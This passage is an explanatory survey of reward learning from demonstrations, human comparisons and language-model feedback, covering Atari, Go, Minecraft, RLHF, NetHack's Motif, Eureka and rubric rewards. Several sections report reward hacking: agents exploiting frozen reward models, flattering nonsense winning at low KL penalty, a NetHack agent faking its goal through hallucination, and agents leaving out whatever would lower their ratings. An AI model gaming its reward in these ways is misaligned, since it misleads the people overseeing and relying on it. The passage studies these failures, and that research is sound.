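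Scherer and colleagues kept π0.5 fixed and had the robot perform the average of π0.5's action and the small policy's. They tested this on six simulated tasks with 200 demonstrations each. The success rate rose from 14% to 92% on a threading task and reached at least 90% on five of the six tasks. It did not improve significantly on the sixth, a nut-assembly task, but every other method made the robot worse there. The best competing method, which learned from sparse rewards, matched theirs on three tasks and beat it on one.

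They also had a real robot arm push a cube along a track with a rounded tool that the cube easily slipped off. After about 28 minutes of practice, the robot succeeded nearly every time. π0.5 succeeded only about half the time when it was given the same amount of additional data in the form of demonstrations. Practice was more useful here because it exposed the robot to its own mistakes.

Scherer and colleagues still had to shift all the rewards below zero to keep the robot from stalling just short of success, which is also a risk with DrS. They also relied on the simulator to signal when the robot had finished. Because the reward measures agreement with the cloned policy, it is higher for whatever the demonstrators regularly did. If they hesitated before each insertion, the robot gets more reward for hesitating too.

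## 2013–2024: demonstrations and human comparisons in deep reinforcement learning

When a task already has a reward function, such as a computer game's score, demonstrations don't have to be used to infer one and only have to help the agent find the reward. Atari games became the usual test of this after DeepMind introduced deep Q-learning in 2013. The method replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network that estimates the value of each action from the screen image.

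Deep Q-learning did well on many of the games, but not on Montezuma's Revenge. To earn the first reward, a player has to climb down a ladder, cross a rope, climb down another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder to a key. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) reports that random button presses earn a reward about once in half a million steps. Deep Q-learning still scored 0 after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

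### Starting from demonstrations

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, had a person play each of 42 Atari games three to twelve times. For Montezuma's Revenge, this produced five recordings totaling about 18,000 steps. The agent first trained only on the recordings. It then played by itself and learned from a mixture of its own play and the recordings, which it never discarded.

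Q-learning alone makes poor use of recordings. Its updates rely on the highest estimate in the next state, but a recording shows the result of only one action per state. The network's estimates for the other actions are arbitrary, and whichever one happens to be highest spreads to earlier states. Hester and colleagues therefore added a penalty:

max over a [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the expert's action, and m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. If the estimate is 2.0 for the expert's action and 1.5 for the best alternative, the penalty is 1.5 + 0.8 − 2.0 = 0.3. The penalty is zero once the estimate for the expert's action is at least 0.8 above every other. The estimates must also fit the rewards, so reinforcement learning can continue from them.

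In Montezuma's Revenge, this agent averaged 4,638 points. A similar agent without demonstrations averaged 0.1, and one that only imitated the recordings averaged 576. The human demonstrator scored between 32,300 and 34,900. Across the 42 games, the imitation-only agent never matched the demonstrator, but the agent that combined imitation with reinforcement learning beat the best demonstration in 14.

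The demonstrations helped most at the beginning. The agent trained with them scored higher over the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games, and the agent without them needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. However, the agent without demonstrations eventually reached a higher best score in 22 games, often by a small margin. In Video Pinball, it scored 101,340, compared with 19,123 for the agent with demonstrations. The demonstrator's own scores ranged from 8,409 to 32,420.

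One possible reason is that the penalty applies to the recordings throughout training, so it keeps pushing the agent to imitate a mediocre expert. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried phasing out the penalty in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Performance improved in the driving game Enduro, where the demonstrator was weak, but dropped in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent depended on the demonstrations.

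### Practicing from the end of a demonstration

Salimans and Chen used a single demonstration as a source of starting points for their agent, not as behavior to imitate. They recorded a game that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes. At first, the agent started each practice episode from a state near the end of the recording and learned to earn points from there by ordinary reinforcement learning. Once at least 20% of its attempts scored as well as the demonstration had from the same point, Salimans and Chen moved the starting point earlier in the recording.

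In the hospital corridor, the robot would start at the last junction, where a random choice takes it to the desk half the time. After learning that turn, it would start one junction earlier. Each of the 20 turns takes on the order of 20 steps to learn, so the whole route takes on the order of 400 steps instead of a million attempts. Salimans and Chen confirmed in a similar chain that training time grew with the square of the length, whereas it grew exponentially for an agent that always started at the beginning.

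Their agent scored 74,500 in Montezuma's Revenge. It collected diamonds that the demonstration had missed and used a key that reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen hadn't known about. But the policy was brittle, and its average score fell to about 10,000 under "sticky actions", a standard test in which the game repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. The method also worked much worse on some other games, such as Pitfall. And it needs to return to any recorded state, which is possible in a simulator but not in a real hospital.

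### Systems that produce their own demonstrations

With such a simulator, an agent may not need a person's demonstration. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, identified two reasons why agents explore badly: they lose track of promising places they have visited, and their random actions keep them from getting back there. Their system, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the states it has reached, treating screens that look alike at low resolution as the same state. It repeatedly does the following:

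1. It picks a state from the archive, favoring promising ones.
2. It restores the simulator to that state.
3. It takes random actions from there.
4. It adds any new states to the archive, along with the actions that led to them.

The best sequences of actions then serve as demonstrations, and an agent practices starting from near their ends, as in Salimans and Chen's method. The table compares scores in Montezuma's Revenge, but small differences mean little because the testing conditions differed.

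| Method | Human demonstrations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | None | 0 |
| Imitation only | Five games | 576 |
| Deep Q-learning from demonstrations | Five games | 4,638 |
| Restarting along a demonstration | One game | 74,500 |
| The same, with sticky actions | One game | about 10,000 |
| Go-Explore, with sticky actions | None | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore with handmade features, with sticky actions | None | 1,731,645 |

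An average human player scores 4,753, and the human record was 1.2 million. The handmade features gave Go-Explore the player's level, room, position in the room and keys. These features also encode human knowledge, but about what is worth tracking rather than what to do.

Go-Explore also trained a simulated robot arm that was rewarded only for putting an object on the correct shelf, which was sometimes behind a latched door. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm found no rewards in a billion frames. The arm trained with Go-Explore succeeded in 99% of trials.

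### Go without human games

Go also has a very sparse reward, because only the final result counts. The early versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves of human players. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only from games against itself.

Self-play removes the exploration problem because one side always wins, so the training data includes successes from the first game. The program's opponent is always roughly as strong as it is, so the odds are about even and each result carries close to one bit of information.

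AlphaGo Zero also gets denser supervision from looking ahead. Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by a network that outputs move probabilities p and a prediction v of the winner. The search results in better move probabilities, π. The network then trains to minimize

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights, where z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second term is the log loss from behavior cloning, with the program's own search as the expert. Every position therefore comes with a recommended distribution of moves, even though the only reward is the result of the game.

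After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. To test what human games would have added, Silver and colleagues trained the same kind of network to predict experts' moves. This network was better at predicting human moves and played better at first, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero overtook it in strength within 24 hours.

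That comparison is between self-play and pure imitation. AlphaGo Master combined the two. It used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but also human games and handmade features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. The match shows that a Go program does not need human games. It is weaker evidence that human games held Master back, because the handmade features could also explain the loss.

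### Minecraft with and without human videos

The game Minecraft has no opponent that improves along with the agent. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained an agent at OpenAI to play it with a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions per second. A player already facing a tree must hold the attack button for 60 consecutive actions to get one log. An agent with a one-half chance of attacking at each action would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

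The internet has many Minecraft videos, but they don't show which buttons the players pressed. Baker and colleagues paid people to play while software recorded their actions, and trained a network on 1,962 hours of this data to infer each action from the frames before *and after* it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, since a view that swings to the left shows that the player moved the mouse to the left. The network identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. Baker and colleagues used it to label about 70,000 hours of videos, then trained an agent on the labeled videos by behavior cloning.

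The cloned agent learned to chop down trees and make crafting tables, but it made only 0.19 tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After more cloning, on videos of the early game and of house building, it learned to make stone tools. Through reinforcement learning, it then learned to make diamond tools, which takes a skilled person more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. The agent was still clumsy after cloning, but it occasionally succeeded, so it could learn from rewards.

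A few months later, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first agent to collect diamonds without human examples. It learns a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of its actions, and practices inside that model. However, DreamerV3 had an easier task than OpenAI's agent because it could craft an item with a single command. Its successor, Dreamer 4, used human recordings and obtained diamonds without practicing in the real game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 did much better than OpenAI's cloned agent while using 100 times less data.

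Human examples were necessary when the agent had no other way to reach its first rewards. Simulator resets, self-play and simpler controls each provided another way, but many real tasks offer none of these. Imitation limited performance mainly when matching the expert remained part of the training objective. Salimans and Chen's agent could surpass its demonstration because it used the recording only to choose where to practice.

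### When there is no score

It is unclear how to write a reward function for scrambling an egg. If the designers have an overseer who makes good decisions, the overseer can demonstrate the task, and the agent can learn from the demonstrations through imitation learning or inverse reinforcement learning. In *direct supervision*, the overseer instead evaluates what the agent does.

Suppose the task is to build a tower of blocks. The overseer stacks the blocks quickly, and the tower stays up 99% of the time. The agent is clumsier, so its tower always falls when it works quickly. It should stack slowly, but if it is trained to imitate the overseer, it will probably stack quickly and fail, because the overseer does that 1% of the time and never stacks slowly.

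The agent can learn from inverse reinforcement learning that the overseer likes standing towers. But an overseer who builds near-perfect towers never has to make the tradeoffs the agent faces, between a tall tower and a stable one or between quality and time. Direct supervision works best here because the overseer can watch a slow success and a quick collapse and say which is better.

Direct supervision works only if the overseer can recognize good work. Suppose an agent asked to draw an original picture copies an existing one with a few changes. The overseer might have to compare the result with every picture in existence to detect the copying, even though the agent needed only one. Even an overseer much smarter than the agent may lack information about how the agent produced its work. Asking the agent to explain may not help, because an agent rewarded for high ratings has a reason to leave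 out whatever would lower them.

The other two methods have the same difficulty. In adversarial imitation, the discriminator has to distinguish original pictures from copies, which is just as hard. A reward function inferred from the overseer's behavior acts as a direct supervisor once the agent starts training on it.

A good overseer's time is also expensive. In *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but has to do well on all of them. It can use the other episodes to learn how the world usually responds to its actions. It can also train a model to predict the rewards it doesn't see, but may then learn behavior that scores well only according to the model.

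### A reward model from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied direct supervision by training a reward model. A person watches two clips of the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores.

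The reward model r̂ is a network that assigns a reward to each step. It predicts the person's choice with the formula

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σ₁ r̂) / [exp(Σ₁ r̂) + exp(Σ₂ r̂)]

where Σ₁ r̂ and Σ₂ r̂ are the sums of the predicted rewards in the two clips. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn comparisons into scores. It makes the same assumption as noisy rationality, applied to a choice between clips. If the rewards add up to 2 in the first clip and 1 in the second, the person should prefer the first with probability 0.73. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

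People sometimes press the wrong button, even when the clips differ greatly. If the clips' reward sums differ by 10, the formula gives a wrong answer a probability of about 0.00005, so fitting a single mistake would distort the network's rewards. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which keeps every probability at 0.05 or above.

The agent practices with rewards from the reward model r̂ while people compare clips of its latest behavior and r̂ trains on all the comparisons so far. People judge less than 1% of the agent's behavior, and r̂ supplies a reward for every step of the rest.

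On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent learned substantially in most of the seven games, but it never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

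In the robotics tasks, 1,400 comparisons generated by a program from the true reward produced slightly better results than the true reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to reward whatever usually comes before a high reward. This is useful shaping, but the model no longer separates value from utility, because it also rewards steps toward success. In Enduro, people also rewarded steps toward success. They favored clips in which the car made any progress toward passing another, and the agent learned better from their comparisons than from the game's score.

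The comparisons have to continue during training. In Pong, an agent whose reward model had trained only on early behavior sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played extremely long rallies.

### Combining demonstrations and comparisons

A person comparing clips can only choose among things the agent already does. If the agent never reaches the key in Montezuma's Revenge, no clip shows it doing so, and the person has little to choose between. Ibarz and colleagues point out that comparisons also provide only a few hundred bits per hour. They combined comparisons with demonstrations in nine Atari games, without giving the agent access to the score.

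The agent first learned from the recordings that Hester and colleagues had used. It then practiced for 50 million steps with a reward model trained on up to 6,800 comparisons. In most runs, a program supplied the comparisons by checking which clip earned more points. This made it possible to measure how well the reward model had learned. In the other runs, people supplied the comparisons.

With only about 1,000 comparisons, the agent beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. It became better than human players at Pong and Enduro. Private Eye was the main exception, because comparisons made the agent worse there unless the reward model also learned from the demonstrations. To train it this way, Ibarz and colleagues paired clips of the agent's early play with clips from the demonstrations and automatically marked the demonstration as better. This helped in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's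 Revenge but hurt in Breakout, where the demonstrator had never used the best strategy, sending the ball behind the wall of bricks.

Without demonstrations, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode of play, was enough to make a clear difference. Across all the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

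Comparisons also don't record how much better one option is than the other. A choice between 10 and 11 points looks the same as one between 10 and 100, and the model can learn the difference only from other pairs that connect them. In the submarine game Seaquest, the reward model didn't capture how much more bringing divers to the surface is worth than shooting enemies. The agent never learned to surface and scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for the same learning method trained on the true score.

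People's comparisons worked about as well as the program's in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Between 5% and 10% of their answers were mistakes, and Montezuma's Revenge is especially sensitive to these. The rest of the problem came from people's attempts to help. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't subtract points for dying, so the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit when play restarted. This resembles Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle, which collected its bonus by riding in circles.

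Ibarz and colleagues then froze the finished reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents never did significantly better than agents trained alongside their reward model, even though they had a good reward model from the start, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They found behavior that the model wrongly scored highly, so their predicted reward rose while their game score collapsed. When people kept comparing clips during training, the exploitation didn't last, because they could mark such behavior as bad soon after it appeared. This works only for exploits that people can recognize in a clip of less than two seconds.

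### The same order in language models

Developers of language models adopted the same order, starting with examples to imitate and then adding comparisons. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages. Pretraining is behavior cloning on a huge amount of text, with the next token as the expert's action. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good responses to instructions. In the third stage, people choose the better of two responses, a reward model learns from their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to score well on the reward model.

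OpenAI's InstructGPT, released in 2022, made this sequence well known. People wrote example responses for GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked several responses from the resulting model. They preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The order makes sense for the same reason as in Montezuma's Revenge, because people can't usefully compare outputs made of random tokens. But the reward model in these systems is usually frozen before reinforcement learning begins, and agents in the Atari experiments exploited frozen reward models. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the supervised fine-tuned model.

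### Why the penalty turns the original model into a prior

Let p₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives to a response y to some prompt, and p(y) the probability under the new model. Let r(y) be the score from the reward model. Training maximizes

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log[p(y)/p₀(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far p has moved from p₀. It is 0 if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from p₀.

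To find the best p, define a new distribution

p\*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log[p\*(y)/p₀(y)] + β log Z

Substituting this for r(y) in the objective cancels p₀ and leaves

β log Z − β Σ p(y) log[p(y)/p\*(y)]

The first term doesn't depend on p. The second is β times the divergence of p from p\*, so the objective is highest when p equals p\*. The best policy is therefore

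p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) in place of the likelihood, the factor by which evidence changes the odds. In this sense, the prior comes from the examples people wrote and the evidence from their comparisons. Two responses with the same score keep their original relative probabilities, and a response that the original model would never produce keeps a probability of zero, however high its score.

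For example, suppose the original model answers a question in one of three ways. Half the time it gives a good explanation, which the reward model scores at 1. It gives a bare answer 49% of the time, which scores 0, and flattering nonsense 1% of the time, which the reward model mistakenly scores at 3.

| | Good explanation | Bare answer | Flattering nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 49% | 1% |
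| β = 1 | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| β = 0.5 | 45% | 6% | 49% |
| β = 0.25 | 2% | 0.03% | 98% |

With β = 1, training mostly replaces bare answers with good explanations. As β shrinks, the model's behavior depends more on the scores and less on the prior, and the one response that the reward model misjudges comes to dominate the outputs. A large β limits the damage from such errors but also limits how much the model can learn from correct scores.

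This prior is over behavior, as in Syed and Schapire's method, whereas the priors in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning are over reward functions. It contains a great deal of information about how people write, but it does not explicitly represent what they want. If the original model often produced flattering nonsense, the prior would favor it too.

### Spreading one score over many tokens

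The KL penalty can be calculated for every token, since the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The reward model's score is given only at the end of the response, and as Chan and colleagues point out, the KL penalty doesn't indicate how to improve that score.

Chan and colleagues looked for more detail inside the reward model. Most language models are transformers, which use *attention weights* to determine how much each token contributes to a calculation. When a reward model scores a response, its last layer assigns such a weight to every token. The weights αₜ add up to 1, so one can divide the score r among the tokens:

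rₜ = αₜ r

If a three-token response has a score of 2 and the weights are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the tokens receive 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6. Calculating the score already produces the weights, so obtaining them takes almost no extra computation.

Chan and colleagues argue that this is potential-based shaping and therefore leaves the best policy unchanged. Their potential for an unfinished response is the share of the final score assigned to its tokens so far. However, the shaping theorem requires a potential that depends only on the current state, and theirs also depends on tokens the model has yet to write, because both the score and the weights come from the finished response. The shares still add up to the original score, which gives the weaker guarantee that every finished response has the same total reward as before.

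They compared this method with the usual single reward and with spreading the score evenly over all tokens. The table shows the average reward during training.

| Task | Reward at the end | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

For film reviews, using attention to spread the reward let the model reach the best level achieved with a single reward in fewer than half as many steps. In dialogue, dividing the reward evenly worked almost as well as using attention, so most of the gain came from spreading it at all. When Chan and colleagues made the model write longer reviews, training with a single reward became unstable and often failed, but training with either way of spreading the reward stayed stable.

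In the dialogue task, a language model judge chose the attention-trained model's responses 69% of the time. This result matters more than the higher reward, which could also have come from exploiting the reward model. Chan and colleagues saw no sign that their method made such exploitation worse, but they did not explore the question fully.

Attention weights show how much the reward model attended to each token, but not whether that token raised or lowered the score. Because the weights are never negative, using them to divide the score among tokens gives every token a reward with the same sign as the whole score. If a good response contains one false sentence and the reward model attends to it heavily, that sentence's tokens receive a large positive reward.

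## 2018–2026: common knowledge as a source of reward

Someone who plays Montezuma's Revenge for the first time can guess that the ladders are for climbing and that the key opens a door. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such guesses help. They built a similar game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They asked people to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but didn't tell them the goal. The only reward came at the door. They then hid various clues by changing the graphics but not the layout or rules. A new group of 120 people played each version.

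| What the graphics hid | Average time, minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| What each object is (plain colored blocks) | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| What each object is (misleading pictures) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Which surfaces one can walk on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders looking alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual clues about objects | 20 | 40 |

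In the version with misleading pictures, the ladders looked like fire and the spikes like ice cream. Many people quit the hardest version, so the 20-minute figure may understate its difficulty.

Nearly everyone who played the original game fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 did when the objects were plain blocks. The pictures had helped people guess both what the game would reward and how to move around in it, help that a learning agent doesn't have. On a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with normal graphics and 6,500 with the clues hidden. An agent trained with an extra reward for surprising observations needed about 4 million actions in both cases.

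Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed the rewards hidden in the empty space around them. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Separating common sense from the task

A porter who knows not to bump into patients when delivering medicine also knows it when collecting laundry. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, divide the reward function along these lines:

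reward in task t = rₜ(s, a, s′) + f(s, a, s′)

The designer writes rₜ, which specifies the goal of one task. The function f covers how to behave while pursuing a goal. It is the same for every task, and the learner infers it from experts' demonstrations.

The method is a form of adversarial imitation. For each task, a discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the expert:

Dₜ = exp(rₜ + f) / [exp(rₜ + f) + πₜ(a | s)]

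where πₜ is the learner's current policy for that task. Since rₜ is fixed, training can improve the discriminators only by changing f, and the same f has to serve all of them.

If f is learned from a single task, it can include rewards that have nothing to do with common sense. For example, if a nurse demonstrates only one route for delivering medicine, a reward for passing the potted plant on the left fits the demonstration as well as a reward for staying out of intensive care. If other nurses then demonstrate collecting laundry and delivering meals by other routes, a reward tied to places on the first route no longer fits, but a reward for staying out of intensive care still does.

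Glazer and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm. They trained experts to complete tasks such as closing a drawer while moving the arm at a set speed. The set speed stood in for common sense. The reward inferred from one task had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true speed reward, and a new agent trained on it didn't learn the right speed even in the same task. When the demonstrations showed one task with the target in five positions, agents trained on the inferred reward reached 82–93% of the set speed with the target in new positions, but only 20–50% on other tasks. With demonstrations from six tasks, the correlation rose to 0.88 on a task not used in training. A new agent's average speed on that task was 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the expert and 0.32 for an agent that had only the task reward.

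The other rule they tested, on the size of the arm's actions, gave similar results. Both rules are much simpler than handling delicate objects with care, one of the paper's own examples of common sense. Learning a rule like that might take demonstrations of a great many tasks. But people have already written about most of those tasks, and language models learn from that writing.

### A comic strip as a source of norms

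*Goofus & Gallant* is an American comic strip for children in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always does the right thing. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) describes a language model trained on the strip to classify descriptions of behavior as normative, meaning in line with what society expects, or not. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used this classifier as a second source of feedback for agents in text-based games. It gives each action a score N for being normative and a score M for not being normative. They compared three ways to use these scores:

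- multiply the task reward by N
- multiply the task reward by N − M
- leave the task reward alone, and multiply the policy's own score for each action by N − M before choosing one.

In one game, a superhero can stop a bank robbery quickly by beating an informant and shooting the robber, or more slowly by doing the informant a favor and persuading the robber to surrender. An agent trained only on the task reward learned the violent route. With the first two methods, the agent almost always learned the peaceful route, and with the third it usually did.

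In another game, a post office clerk earns rewards for stamping forms and loses the chance to earn one whenever it helps a customer. The agents trained with the first two methods almost never helped, because those formulas give no reward for an action that has no task reward, however good its normative score. The agent trained with the third method helped much more often but earned only about 40% of the highest task score observed.

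The classifier was also sensitive to wording. Crowd workers had written three descriptions of each action, and the superhero agent mixed peaceful and violent actions with one of the three sets. On average, the classifier rated descriptions of shooting the robbers as more normative than descriptions of walking south.

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

The three clerks had access to the same classifier, but only one regularly helped customers, so a system's knowledge of norms doesn't determine how it behaves. An agent could use exactly the same knowledge to break norms. Al Nahian and colleagues point out that reversing the sign of the classifier's output would turn a norm-following agent into a norm-breaking one.

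Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, studied how knowledge of someone else's values can become an agent's own motivation. In their simulation, a caregiver rewards an agent for reaching a green square, and each step forward has a small cost. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver leaves. An ordinary agent soon stops going to the square, because nothing makes up for the cost of getting there. Their alternative agent trains a network to predict the caregiver's rewards, and its total reward is

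U = R_environment + P · R_caregiver + (1 − P) · R_predicted

where P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. This agent kept going to the square as reliably as if the caregiver had stayed. It also learned to cope with more obstacles than it had met under supervision. The last term is essential, since an agent could predict the caregiver's rewards perfectly and still stay put if the predictions didn't count toward its own reward.

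Acting on such predictions also exposes their errors. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to move in loops that the network mistakenly rewarded. The predicted reward rose while the agent reached the square less and less often.

### Suggesting goals worth trying

A classifier can only judge actions that the agent tries. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), a language model also suggests what to try. The agent plays Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, without any reward from the game. At each step, a program describes the agent's surroundings in words, and OpenAI's Codex model suggests goals such as chopping down a nearby tree. A second program describes what the agent then does. Another network turns this description and each suggested goal into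 lists of numbers, E(description) and E(goal), and the reward is their cosine similarity:

reward = E(description) · E(goal) / (‖E(description)‖ ‖E(goal)‖)

If the similarity is below a threshold, the reward is 0. Each goal counts only once per episode, so the agent can't keep collecting rewards for chopping trees.

The agent unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode, compared with fewer than three for agents rewarded for novelty and about nine for one rewarded for sensible goals from the game's own list. Sixty-five percent of Codex's suggestions were sensible and possible in the situation. But Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, so the agent got no reward for this important step in the game. An agent trained this way may not learn skills that are missing from the model's suggestions.

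Du and colleagues also had a simulated robot tidy a house, with a language model deciding where each object belonged. They compared the model's answers with a standard based on many people's judgments. The model recognized between 50% and 87.5% of the correct places, depending on the room. Some answers counted as errors were reasonable, such as putting a vase on the living room table, and they suspect that people disagree about where such things go.

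Disagreements about moral norms matter more than disagreements about where to put a vase. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Al Nahian and colleagues stress that their classifier learned the norms of one Western comic strip, and they propose using other cultures' stories in the same way. Someone would still have to decide whose stories to use. A single reward for placing the vase on the table hides any disagreement about where it belongs. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning could instead treat the usual practice as a prior and update it after watching the household.

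### Comparing events in a game

Language models can also replace the people who compare clips of an agent's behavior. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used Meta's Llama 2 to train an agent in NetHack, a dungeon game that shows messages such as "The door opens." They gave the model pairs of messages and asked which one was the better sign of progress. They then trained a reward model on its choices with the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section. The agent's reward for a message is

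r = r̂ / Nᵝ

where r̂ is the reward model's score, N is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode, and β controls how quickly the reward shrinks with repetition. Scores below a threshold count as 0. Llama 2 never sees the agent's controls, so it can be useful without knowing how to play.

An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. Llama 2 preferred messages about events such as opening a door, which earns no points but usually leads somewhere. The learned reward therefore works partly like a value function, which makes credit assignment easier. The prompt's wording could also steer the agent, which killed 150% more monsters when the prompt favored fighting and collected 106% more gold when it favored gold.

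The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Klissarov and colleagues combined Llama 2's reward with a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, and the agent succeeded in about 30% of episodes, although it almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a yellow mold and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations, then wait near a monster until the monster looked like the oracle. This counted as success because the game only checked whether a character that looked like the oracle was nearby.

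An agent with only the task reward never discovered this trick because it didn't survive long enough. Llama 2's reward taught the agent to survive, which let it exploit the flaw in the task reward. Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, in which two rewards that each lead to acceptable behavior can lead to bad behavior when combined. With a slightly reworded prompt that had nearly the same meaning, the agent went down to look for the real oracle. A designer could not have told from reading the two prompts which one would lead to the hallucinations.

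### Writing the reward as code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write the reward function itself. GPT-4 received a description of a task and the source code of the simulator, apart from the code for the reward. For turning an object in a robot hand, one version of its code computed

0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × closeness − 0.2 × spin

where the terms measured how well the object was aligned with its target, how near the fingertips were to it, and whether it was spinning too fast.

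GPT-4 wrote 16 such functions at a time, and Ma and colleagues trained an agent with each. They then showed GPT-4 the best one, with a summary of how each term had changed during training, and asked for 16 improved versions. Each task had five searches of five rounds, for a total of 400 candidate reward functions. On 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks, the best candidate did at least as well as a reward function written by experts. Without the summary of individual terms, scores on a subset of the tasks fell by 29% on average. Improving a reward function from its overall score alone is a credit-assignment problem, because the score doesn't show which part is at fault.

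Ma and colleagues picked the best of the 16 using a score that already measured success at the task, so GPT-4 was adding shaping to a goal that people had supplied. In one experiment, they replaced the score with a person's written comments to teach a humanoid figure to run. Most of the 20 people who compared the results preferred this figure to one trained with the score, although it ran a little more slowly. Its gait was more stable, which the score did not capture because it mainly measured speed.

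### Principles and rubrics

No program can score an answer to a medical question the way a simulator scores a robot. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic introduced *Constitutional AI*, in which a language model picks whichever of two responses better follows a principle from a written list. These choices train a reward model, as people's choices do in other systems. The same list applies to every request, but from 2025, work such as *Rubrics as Rewards* gave each request its own list of criteria, called a *rubric*.

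Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. A language model acting as judge decides for each criterion whether it holds (g = 1) or not (g = 0), and the reward is

R = [Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g)] / Σ |w|

The first sum covers desirable properties, which have positive weights w, and the second covers undesirable ones, which have negative weights.

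Suppose a patient asks what to do about a missed dose. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining when to take it late, 3 for mentioning when to call a pharmacist, and −4 for advising a double dose. A response that does the first two and avoids the third scores 12/12, or 1. If it also advises a double dose, it scores 8/12, or 0.67. A blank response scores 4/12, or 0.33, so the response with dangerous advice scores higher than a blank one.

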